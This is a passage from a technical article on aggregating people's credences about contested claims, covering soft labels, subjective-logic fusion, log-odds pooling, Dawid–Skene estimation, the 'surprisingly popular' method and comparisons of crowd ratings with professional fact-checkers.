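|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | about 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 70 of 100 | Beta(71, 31) | about 0.045 | 0.21 |

The larger panel gives an estimate almost three times as precise, although its members disagree just as much. With 700 votes out of 1,000, the standard deviation of the estimate would fall to about 0.014, but the variance of the votes would still be 0.21. The soft label is 70/30 in all of these cases. *A Bayesian Evaluation Framework for Subjectively Annotated Visual Recognition Tasks* (2020) describes a soft label as "a mean without variance".

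A file that contains only "Beta(8, 4)" is ambiguous. The distribution could describe how people's credences are spread, in which case asking more people would not narrow it. It could also describe an analyst's uncertainty after ten votes. A record should state which of these the distribution describes and always include the number of raters.

Small panels also tend to understate disagreement. The variance among $n$ raters' answers is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the variance in the whole population, so two raters capture half of it and five capture four fifths. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects this on average. How many raters a project needs depends on how it will use the answers, as the section on training explains.

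### Adding confidence and reliability

The variance split uses every credence as reported and weights every rater equally, but some raters are confident and careless. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) proposes a representation that accounts for each rater's confidence and reliability, and for the disagreement between raters. It uses subjective logic, a formalism Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with unreliable sources.

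For a true-or-false claim, subjective logic represents each rater's answer as three numbers that add up to 1: belief in "true" ($b_T$), belief in "false" ($b_F$) and uncertainty ($u$), the share the rater assigns to neither. If "true" and "false" start out equally likely, the probability of "true" is $b_T + u/2$.

Suppose Ann answers "true" with an uncertainty of 0.2 and Ben answers "false" with an uncertainty of 0.4. Past work suggests a reliability of 0.9 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. We multiply each person's beliefs by their reliability and move the remainder to uncertainty. Then we combine the two opinions:

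$$b_T = \frac{b_{T1}u_2 + b_{T2}u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}$$

The formula for $b_F$ has the same form as the one for $b_T$.

| Opinion | Belief in "true" | Belief in "false" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's answer | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ann, adjusted for reliability | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Ben's answer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ben, adjusted for reliability | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
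| Combined | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The combined probability of "true" is about 0.77. Every opinion with nonzero uncertainty corresponds to a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 2b_T/u$ and $\beta = 1 + 2b_F/u$, which for the combined opinion is roughly Beta(6.1, 1.9). These parameters are sums of votes. The uniform starting point adds 1 to each side, Ann adds 5.1 votes for "true", and Ben adds 0.9 of a vote for "false".

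This rule, cumulative fusion, treats every rater as a new piece of evidence, so the uncertainty shrinks as raters join, even if they disagree strongly. With very many raters, only an ordinary soft label remains. If the raters give plain probabilities and nobody has scored their reliability, the result is a soft label from the start. Panels A, B and C would all become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the representation would lose the difference between them that the variance split recovers.

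How the ratings are coded also matters. A developer could represent each of panel A's ratings as a belief of 0.2 in "true" and an uncertainty of 0.8, which still gives a probability of 0.6 per person. Cumulative fusion would then turn ten people at 0.6 into a combined probability of 0.86. That may be sensible if each of them has seen different evidence, but not if they have all read the same article. An averaging rule would leave the panel at 0.6. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) lists several fusion rules and notes that applications differ in whether their sources have seen dependent evidence. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, warns that no single rule suits every situation. Choosing a rule is part of estimating the truth, which the next section covers.

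Vasilakes and colleagues tested the encodings on simulated data with ten artificial raters per item. When they varied the raters' reliability, the encodings' average distance from the true distribution was 0.13, compared with 0.31 for vote shares (0 would be a perfect match). When they removed unreliable raters before computing the vote shares, the vote shares' distance fell to 0.18, so most of the encodings' advantage disappeared. Results on four real datasets were mixed, and simpler soft-label methods often did better. None of those datasets contained all three kinds of information, so the full method remains untested on real raters. For now, the encodings are better suited to producing training targets from a detailed record than to replacing the record.

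### How the question limits the answers

Even storing one row per rater preserves only as much detail as the answer format allowed. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* (Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker, 2021) compared two formats. Some participants answered yes or no to "Is the content of this message true?" Others gave the likelihood that it was true on a scale from 0 to 100. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record confidence, or any change of mind that stays on the same side of the halfway point, such as a fall from 90 to 60.

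The 900 participants worked in groups of 20 and answered three times, seeing a summary of the group's previous answers before the second and third rounds. Groups that exchanged likelihoods were more likely to correct an initial mistake. They had done about as well as the others in the first round, so the benefit came from what people could learn from one another, and the result is not evidence that a slider alone makes people more accurate. A project that uses such discussion should still keep the first-round answers, since the later ones are no longer independent.

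Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give a more extreme version of panel A, in which all the raters vote for the same label, but each is only 51% sure of it. They therefore asked raters for the most probable label and its probability, an optional second label and its probability, and any labels that were definitely wrong. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses a shorter form with one label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an optional second label. It adjusts the stated confidences before using them.

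Collins and colleagues report that raters took a median of 32 seconds per image to give probabilities, against about 1.8 seconds to give a single label in an earlier dataset. They needed only about six raters per image, compared with 51 in the earlier dataset, but the total rating time was still higher, at about 192 seconds per image against 92. A true-or-false claim needs only one probability, so the extra time should be smaller. Collins and colleagues also asked raters to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so the answers could mix a rater's own credence with a forecast of the vote share.

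Existing software has a similar ambiguity. *Soft Label / Probability Distribution*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, describes one slider per label, with the sliders adding up to 100 and the result stored as a list such as positive 40, neutral 35, negative 25. In one sample question, raters distribute points by how much each label applies, which gives degrees of fit. In another, they distribute points to reflect their uncertainty, which gives credences. The stored numbers look the same in both cases. Because the total is fixed, someone who has studied the evidence and found it evenly balanced also gives the same 50/50 as someone who has never thought about the question.

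Five-point scales are quicker, but the distance between their points is unclear. HowTruthful, a website built by the programmer Bruce Lewis, uses 1 for false, 3 for debatable and 5 for true, and Lewis advises users not to tie the points to percentages. In his example, "I won't get wet" without an umbrella and "I won't get hurt" without a seatbelt could be equally probable, yet a sensible user might rate the first true and the second false because the stakes are much higher for the second. Such ratings may help someone make decisions, but nobody can later recover a credence from them.

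In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had crowd workers rate 180 political statements on scales with three, six and 101 levels, with ten workers per statement on each scale. On the 101-level scale, 35% of ratings were multiples of ten and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100, so raters used far fewer levels than were available. 25% of workers completed the task on that scale, compared with 35% on the three-level scale. Average ratings of the same statements correlated only weakly to moderately across scales (roughly 0.35 to 0.6). This is probably partly because different people used each scale, but converting ratings from one scale to another is still unreliable.

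Evidence on the best number of levels is mixed. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) cites earlier work in which ratings on a hundred-level scale agreed slightly better with experts, while *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, reports that coarse scales with about three levels are more suitable. The thesis also describes a task with separate ratings for seven qualities, among them correctness, precision, completeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. This lets raters mark a statement as accurate but incomplete, instead of giving it a vague middle value on a single truth scale. For the variance split, a scale from 0 to 100 with an explicit question about probability is the most direct choice, even if people mostly answer in tens.

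Whatever the scale, raters need a way to decline to answer. Suppose six people answer "true" and four answer "can't tell". If the developer drops the four, the share for "true" is 100%. If the developer codes them as 0.5, the mean is 0.8. Only storing "can't tell" as a third category preserves the six-to-four split. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the share of "unknown" answers as a sign of how ambiguous an item is, which requires a dataset that keeps them. "Can't tell" may mean that the rater lacks knowledge, that nobody has enough evidence, or that the sentence is unclear. Raters could tell the developer which one they mean with one extra click if each had its own option.

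### What to put in the record

A record of a contested claim needs to include not only the ratings but also some information about the claim and the raters. The entries below for the coffee claim are invented.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | the claim, the question, the scale and the instructions | separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about meaning |
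| Date | 3 March 2026 | showing which evidence could have been available |
| Evidence shown | two study summaries, no web search | separating informed judgments from guesses |
| Rater-level answers | rater 07: 0.8, first round | computing any summary later |
| Recruitment | paid online panel, US adults, party and age recorded | judging whom the answers represent |
| Later resolution | none yet | checking the ratings against the truth |

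The instructions should be stored with the wording because they can create artificial agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a research team that wanted its raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters did agree under the resulting scheme, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

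The evidence field should record both what the project gave raters and what they found themselves. Roitero and colleagues showed workers each statement with its speaker and year, gave them a search engine that excluded the sites with the expert verdicts, and required them to support each rating with a web address. A later reader can therefore check whether two raters disagreed about the same source or used different ones.

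Recruitment matters just as much. Kraus and Kroll recommend asking whether the raters represent the relevant population, because raters' answers on subjective tasks depend on their experiences and beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues' participants were 43% Democrats and 23% Republicans, and Roitero and colleagues' workers leaned the same way. An average over either group would give Democrats nearly twice the weight of Republicans. Anyone with the rater-level data can reweight it by party if the project recorded affiliation. Personal details like this can also identify raters, so a public version should use random rater codes and broad categories for age and income.

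A resolution should go into a new field with its own date and source, leaving the old answers unchanged. For the 3SUM hypothesis, the entry would be "false, October 2026, by proof", next to any credences collected earlier. Many claims, including the one about coffee, may never be resolved, in which case the field should stay empty rather than record the majority view.

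## Estimating from the ratings whether a claim is true

To estimate from ten people's credences whether the coffee claim is true, we need a pooling rule, a formula that combines the ratings into one verdict or probability. For panel C (six people at 0.8, four at 0.3), common rules give probabilities from 60% to 99%. They differ so much because each is right under a different assumption about how the raters formed their views.

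### Four pooling rules

Majority vote, the rule used to set most hard labels, works well if the raters are about equally reliable, are each right more often than wrong, and make their mistakes independently.

The mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$, gives people with strong views more influence. *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it is exactly right. Suppose all raters have the same evidence, and each imagines ten situations that fit it and reports the fraction in which the claim is true. If the claim is true in eight of one person's situations and three of another's, their ratings are 0.8 and 0.3. The mean is 0.55, which matches the 11 of 20 situations in which the claim is true.

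The other two rules use log odds. The odds of a credence $r$ are $r/(1-r)$, and the log odds, written $\mathrm{logit}(r)$, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are 0 for a credence of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.8 and −0.85 for 0.3. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log odds back into a probability. Averaging the log odds gives

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{logit}(r_i)\right)$$

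and summing them gives

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_i \mathrm{logit}(r_i)\right)$$

Summing is correct if the raters are well calibrated and have independent evidence, and if the claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone saw the evidence. Suppose two doctors run different tests, and each concludes that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. Each test gives odds of 4 to 1, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both doctors had read the same test result, the probability would still be 80%, which is the average. Averaging therefore suits raters who share their evidence and differ only by random noise.

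For panel C, the log odds add up to $6 \times 1.386 - 4 \times 0.847 = 4.93$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. Their average is 0.493, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

| Rule | Panel A (ten at 0.6) | Panel B (six at 1, four at 0) | Panel C (six at 0.8, four at 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | true | true | true |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average log odds | 0.60 | undefined | 0.62 |
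| Summed log odds | 0.98 | undefined | 0.99 |

Like the 0.86 that cumulative fusion gave earlier, the 0.98 for panel A is reasonable only if the ten people have separate evidence.

Neither log-odds rule gives a result for panel B, because the log odds of 1 are infinite, those of 0 are minus infinity, and six infinities minus four infinities is undefined. If no one had given a rating of 0, a single rating of 1 would make the result 1 regardless of the other ratings. The usual remedy is to trim extreme ratings, for example by replacing 1 with 0.99 and 0 with 0.01. Averaging the log odds for panel B then gives 0.71, but trimming to 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.64, and trimming to 0.999 and 0.001 gives 0.80, so the result depends largely on an arbitrary choice. Raters use the ends of the scale often enough for this to matter in practice.

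Summing and averaging the log odds always give probabilities on the same side of 0.5, so the two methods differ only in how confident the result is. Most real panels lie between the two assumptions, because people's evidence partly overlaps. A compromise is to multiply the average log odds by $k$, the number of independent raters the panel is equivalent to. For panel C, $k = 3$ would give 0.81. However, $k$ can't be estimated from the ten ratings of a single claim.

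### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

If the same people rate many claims, we can also use their answers to estimate how reliable each person is. This is circular, because we need to know which claims are true to score the raters, and we need the raters' scores to weigh their answers. Dawid and Skene got around this by estimating the truth of the claims and the reliability of the raters together.

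In the version for true-or-false claims, each claim has a hidden truth value. Each rater $j$ has two accuracy rates, which Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call by their medical names. Sensitivity, $a_j$, is the probability that the rater says "true" when the claim is true. Specificity, $b_j$, is the probability that the rater says "false" when it is false. Two rates are necessary because some people are credulous and others are suspicious of everything. Given the truth, the model treats the raters' errors as independent. The estimation then runs as follows:

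1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being true, $p_i$, such as its vote share.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if these probabilities were fractions of a true claim.
3. Use the new accuracy rates to recompute the probability of each claim with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, suppose four claims have provisional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to an expected 2.2 true claims, which leaves 1.8 false ones. Suppose a rater said "true" to the first two claims and "false" to the other two. The rater correctly identified an expected 1.7 of the 2.2 true claims, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.77. The rater also correctly identified an expected 1.5 of the 1.8 false claims, so the estimated specificity is 0.83.

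In step 3, a verdict of "true" from rater $j$ multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $a_j/(1-b_j)$, and a verdict of "false" multiplies them by $(1-a_j)/b_j$. Suppose two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 say "true", and a third with 0.9 for both says "false". If the odds start at 1, they become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.25$$

That is a probability of 0.2, so the one good rater outweighs the two mediocre ones. Statisticians call this alternating procedure expectation maximisation, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

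A rater who says "true" to 40% of claims regardless of whether they are true has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.6. Both multipliers are then 1, and the rater has no influence. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.4, the rater is wrong more often than right, and a verdict of "true" counts against the claim. Stinson and colleagues expect this to give some protection against a few saboteurs, but a clever saboteur could earn a good score on ordinary claims and then lie about an important one.

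The same feature creates a second solution. The model fits the ratings equally well if we swap true and false for every claim and assume that the good raters reliably give wrong answers. Han and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring every rater to be better than chance. Starting the estimation from the vote shares usually has a similar effect. Either way, we have to assume that people are, on the whole, more right than wrong, because the ratings alone can't show this.

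Raters earn high scores by agreeing with other raters. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) finds, using simulations and analytical arguments, that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent under a wide range of conditions, if their estimates are independent and unbiased.

The independence assumption fails when some claims are harder than others, because many raters make mistakes on the same claims. Han and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene model on two datasets, one of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early tooth decay and one of sentence pairs rated by crowd workers. They compared artificial ratings generated by the fitted model with the real ones, and the model failed this check. The models that passed kept separate sensitivities and specificities and added a difficulty for each item. In a simple version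 of these models, the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(\alpha_j - \beta_i)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ the item's difficulty. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 27% of the time on a misleading item of difficulty 3.

Stinson and colleagues extend the Dawid–Skene approach to credences. They replace each rater's two accuracy rates with two histograms of five equal bins, one for the person's ratings of true claims and one for their ratings of false claims. The two alternating steps stay the same. If a rater puts 40% of true claims and 20% of false claims in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1, a rating of 0.9 from that person doubles the odds that the claim is true. Taken at face value, the rating would multiply the odds by nine. The histograms therefore correct overconfidence without needing to know in advance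 which claims are true. They also mostly solve the problem with panel B, since a rating of 1 is treated like any other rating in the top bin.

### A test on 1,200 claims

Stinson and colleagues compared these methods on claims they knew to be true or false. They recruited American citizens through the website Prolific and showed them 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as "The first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s". Half of the claims were true, and the set covered six subjects equally, from geography to sports. Participants rated each claim by clicking on a bar from 0% to 100% within 20 seconds. Of the 504 participants, 376 completed all six sessions and rated every claim, which gave 451,200 ratings.

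To compare the methods, Stinson and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5.

| Method | Ratings per claim | Claims of known truth used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random | 1 | 0 | about 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | 0 | about 70% |
| Mean | 100 | 0 | about 75% |
| Average log odds | 50 or more | 0 | about 77% |
| Average log odds after correcting each rater | 50 or more | 600 | about 82% |
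| Five-bin histogram model | 50 or more | 0 | about 83% |

Recording credences helped even with the simplest rule, since the mean of ten ratings was right about 73% of the time. Averaging the log odds did better, which suggests that extreme ratings should count for more than they do in the mean. The histogram model separated true from false claims better than the ordinary Dawid–Skene model when both started from the same ratings, with the Dawid–Skene model using only whether each rating was above 0.5.

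To correct individual raters, Stinson and colleagues fitted two numbers per person on 600 claims of known truth:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(r)}{c_j} - b_j$$

Here $c_j$ is how much the person exaggerates, and $b_j$ is their general leaning towards "true", not the specificity it stood for earlier. With $c_j = 2$ and $b_j = 0$, a rating of 0.9 becomes 0.75. If someone's ratings have nothing to do with the truth, their corrected log odds are near 0 and barely affect the result. The gain in accuracy came from learning which people to trust. Using the same $b_j$ and $c_j$ for the whole group did not improve accuracy, mainly because dividing everyone's log odds by the same number can't move their average across 0.

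The histogram model did as well as this without being given any answers, but it needs many ratings from each person. For projects that have only one rating per person, Stinson and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts whether a claim is true from the mean and variance of its ratings and three further measures of the distribution's shape. With at least 100 claims of known truth to learn from and 75 or more ratings per claim, the formula reached about 83%. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it had no significant advantage over simpler rules. The shape of the distribution helped to predict whether a claim was true, which is a good argument for keeping the full distribution. It is unknown whether the same shapes would be informative for medical or political claims.

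Shared errors may help explain the ceiling of 83%. If people who were right 62% of the time made independent errors, a majority of 101 of them would be right about 99% of the time. The actual majority was right only about 70% of the time, which means that participants often made the same mistakes. The problem could easily be worse for contested claims, because people who disagree about politics or health often get their information from different places and share errors within each camp. The participants had a median age of 25, and 82% were white. Stinson and colleagues also varied the feedback participants received on their performance, from none to imaginary coins that encouraged exaggeration, and found no significant effect. The coins were worth nothing, so this is weak evidence about people with a real stake in an answer.

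### Which rules are too confident

A method can give the right verdict but the wrong probability. Stinson and colleagues compared each method's probabilities with how often the claims turned out to be true. Single ratings were overconfident on average. The mean and the average log odds were underconfident, even after the individual corrections. The summed log odds were highly overconfident, and so was the histogram model, though it weighs the raters much better.

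Overlapping evidence explains most of this pattern. If ten people with partly separate evidence all say 0.7, their combined evidence supports more than 0.7, but their average is still 0.7. The sum and the histogram model give estimates that are too extreme, because they count shared evidence once for every person who has it.

To remedy this, Stinson and colleagues applied the correction formula again, this time to the pooled probability. They fitted its two numbers on 100 claims of known truth and tested the result on 950 others, with 10 or 20 ratings per claim. The corrected probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies. If the fitted values were, say, $c = 3$ and $b = 0$, panel C's summed result of 0.99 would become 0.84. A hundred claims are enough because there are only two numbers to estimate, and collecting those claims costs little compared with collecting hundreds of thousands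 of ratings.

However, the correction accounts only for the average overlap. If the 100 claims came from trivia questions, a corrected probability of 0.84 for the coffee claim would be reliable only if people's errors about coffee were about as correlated as their errors on trivia. For most claims, the correction also doesn't change whether the claim is judged true or false, so it can't fix the result when most people are wrong.

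### Why a majority can be reliably wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic statement of the "wisdom of the crowd" effect. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) points out that the theorem also implies the reverse effect. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if each voter independently has a 40% chance of being right about a claim, a majority of 101 voters has only about a 2% chance.

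*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in the study agreed with it, probably because they knew that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The people who said "no" probably knew this too, and also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the difficulty in such cases is that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups, rather than noise. A vote counts the widely known evidence once for every person who has it.

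Their study of art prices shows the same effect among experts. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so a cautious guess for an unfamiliar work is low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000. The professional panel's majority vote was right only 10% of the time.

Weighting the votes by confidence did not help with Philadelphia, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove more generally that no rule based only on the votes and credences for a single question can always find the right answer, even if every rater reasons perfectly. Their proof uses an example with invented numbers, comparing Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

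| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" from common knowledge | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "yes" were correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "no" were correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share of "yes" votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Credence in "yes" among "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Credence in "yes" among "no" voters | 1/6 | 1/6 |

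The credences follow from Bayes' rule. For a "yes" voter on Philadelphia, the calculation is

$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Both questions produce the same rating distribution, with two thirds of the raters at 0.67, one third at 0.17, and a mean of 0.5. Any rule that uses only these ratings must give both questions the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. Even a complete record of credences can therefore lack the information needed to determine whether a claim is true.

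### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues get the missing information by also asking each rater to predict what percentage of other people will say "yes". They then choose the answer that received more votes than the raters predicted.

In the example, a "yes" voter on Philadelphia gives a probability of 2/3 to the world where 20/21 of voters vote "yes" and 1/3 to the world where 2/3 do. The voter therefore expects the fraction of "yes" votes to be $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{6}{7}$. The same calculation gives the other predictions.

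| Predicted share of "yes" votes | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| By "yes" voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| By "no" voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average over all voters | 81% | 42% |
| Actual share | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

An answer gets more votes in a world where it is correct than in one where it is incorrect. Each rater is unsure which world is the actual one, so each prediction of the answer's vote share lies between its shares in the two worlds. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore too low. The proof assumes a very large panel of raters who apply Bayes' rule perfectly and know how the votes would divide in either world. The method still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when raters simply predict the vote for the world they think more likely.

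With more than two options, several answers can beat their predictions at once. Prelec and colleagues then compute a score for each option $k$:

$$V_k = f_k \sum_i \frac{g_{i|k}}{g_{k|i}}$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of votes for $k$, and $g_{i|k}$ is the share that voters for $k$ predict for option $i$. For Philadelphia, "no" scores $\frac{1}{3}\times\left(1+\frac{5/7}{1/7}\right) = 2$ and "yes" scores 0.8, so the score favors "no", as the simpler comparison does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) adapts the idea to panels that rank several alternatives, where each voter gives only part of a ranking.

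Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and art prices. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. The reduction in errors ranged from 14% on general knowledge to 48% on state capitals.

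These questions gave the method unusually many chances to correct the majority, though. Every question about a state capital named the state's most populous city, which people often mistake for the capital. The researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half. In an ordinary mix of claims, the majority would be wrong less often, so the method would help less.

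Later tests on predictions gave weaker results. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. They chose experts with a quiz, except in the basketball study, where most participants came from online forums for fans and gamblers and knew far more than ordinary students.

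| Panel | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students (216 games) | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone (110 races) | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, people who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, people with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
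| Basketball, knowledgeable fans (465 games) | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The surprisingly popular method came first in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but only by a handful of games or races, which could be luck. It came last of the three methods among all the football students and among the self-declared experts. Rutchick and colleagues also report that an earlier football study by other researchers found it worse than majority vote. The statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight beat all three methods in every row. Predicting a game is a hard test for the method because there may be no minority that already knows the answer.

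The method can also fail if raters find the prediction question too hard and guess 50%, which moves the result back towards majority vote. In the general-knowledge test, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items. Raters can also cheat by predicting a very low vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this.

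The method can fail more seriously when people misjudge how common a mistake is. In the survey that Wagner and Abend cite, about 10% of American adults thought the Earth was flat. If the respondents had predicted on average that only 3% would say so, "flat" would have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have selected it. Such a misjudgment violates the assumption that people know how the votes would divide in each world. The method works for Philadelphia because informed people know that their knowledge is rare. It can go wrong for fringe beliefs that are more common than most people suppose, and many contested claims fit that description.

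*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority vote at combining language models' answers. The paper calculated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often those answers occur together, so it did not test whether models can make such predictions when asked.

### What these methods take for granted

Every method here assumes that there is a fact to find, and the formulas don't detect when this assumption is false. Suppose 100 people rate many moral claims. A camp of 60 always agree with each other, the other 40 always take the opposite side, and each camp says "true" to half of the claims. If the Dawid–Skene procedure starts from the vote shares, its first round gives everyone in the larger camp a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, and everyone in the smaller camp 0.4. Each verdict from the larger camp then multiplies the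 odds that this camp is right by 1.5. So does each opposing verdict from the smaller camp, because the model now treats its members as wrong more often than right. On every claim, the odds in favour of the larger camp's answer reach $1.5^{100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1.

After one round, the procedure turns a 60/40 split into near-certainty, and in the next it estimates the smaller camp's accuracy at almost zero. This result is meaningless if there is no moral truth, and if there is one, the procedure has assumed that the larger camp knows it. The same calculation would apply to factual claims on which two groups trust opposite sources. The section "How the majority's view enters the data and the model" covers which groups end up outnumbered in real datasets.

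Ambiguous claims cause a milder version of the trouble, because the model records a difference in reading as a difference in accuracy.

The methods also fail when all the raters make the same error. No formula could have inferred from specialists' opinions in 2024 that the 3SUM hypothesis was false, because none of the specialists had the evidence. The surprisingly popular method would also have failed, because it can only find what some of the raters know. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence", a question the panel may be able to answer.

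Partly shared errors are more misleading, because agreement among the sources that share them can be mistaken for accuracy. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied 13 AI agents built on only five underlying models. On a set of exam questions, the largest group, six agents that shared a model, were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four agents built on a different model were right 76% to 83% of the time. Standard methods for estimating reliability ranked the larger, weaker group highest because its members agreed, and these methods did worse than majority vote.

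Berti-Equille's remedy is to count each group of agents that share a model, or that agree suspiciously often, as roughly one vote. Compared with majority vote, this raised accuracy from 62% to 72% on 160 questions and from 67% to 71% on 10,000. But it lowered accuracy when the largest group was also the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could predict whether discounting would help or hurt unless the answers were already known. Human raters who follow the same newspaper or influencer could produce a pattern similar to that of agents that share a model.

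On three of the four benchmarks Berti-Equille used, picking the best single agent with 20 labelled questions beat every combination method tested. Stinson and colleagues used 100 claims to correct the probabilities in their study. Given both results, a small answer key is the most useful resource for a project that wants to estimate truth. For many contested claims, the closest thing to an answer key is a set of verdicts by professional fact-checkers, who sometimes disagree with each other.

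## How crowd ratings compare with professional fact-checkers

Researchers usually treat professional fact-checkers' verdicts on disputed news stories and politicians' statements as the correct answers, so it matters how often fact-checkers agree with one another.

### 207 articles flagged by Facebook

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings of 207 articles by three freelance fact-checkers and 1,128 Americans on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Facebook's algorithms had picked out articles that dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to mislead, or were spreading widely. Allen and colleagues drew the 207 at random from those with a factual claim in the headline or lede (the opening lines). All three fact-checkers researched every article, while the Americans each rated 20 after seeing only the headline and lede.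 Both groups scored several qualities related to accuracy, which Allen and colleagues averaged into one rating, and also chose "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell".

The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. All three chose the same verdict for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. When Allen and colleagues discussed the larger disagreements with the fact-checkers after a trial round, they found that these came from reasoned differences rather than sloppiness. A second panel, made up of four journalists, agreed only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.67.

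The crowds contained equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters saw the publisher's name, the correlation with the fact-checkers was 0.58 with eight ratings per article and 0.66 with 22. When they did not see it, 12 ratings gave 0.57. Neither 0.58 nor 0.57 was significantly below 0.62, the average correlation between the fact-checkers themselves. Ten ratings cost about $0.90.

This comparison flatters the crowd. The 0.62 is the agreement between two individual fact-checkers, whereas Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of all three. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the three fact-checkers' ratings vary equally, we can convert a correlation with their average into one with a single fact-checker by multiplying it by

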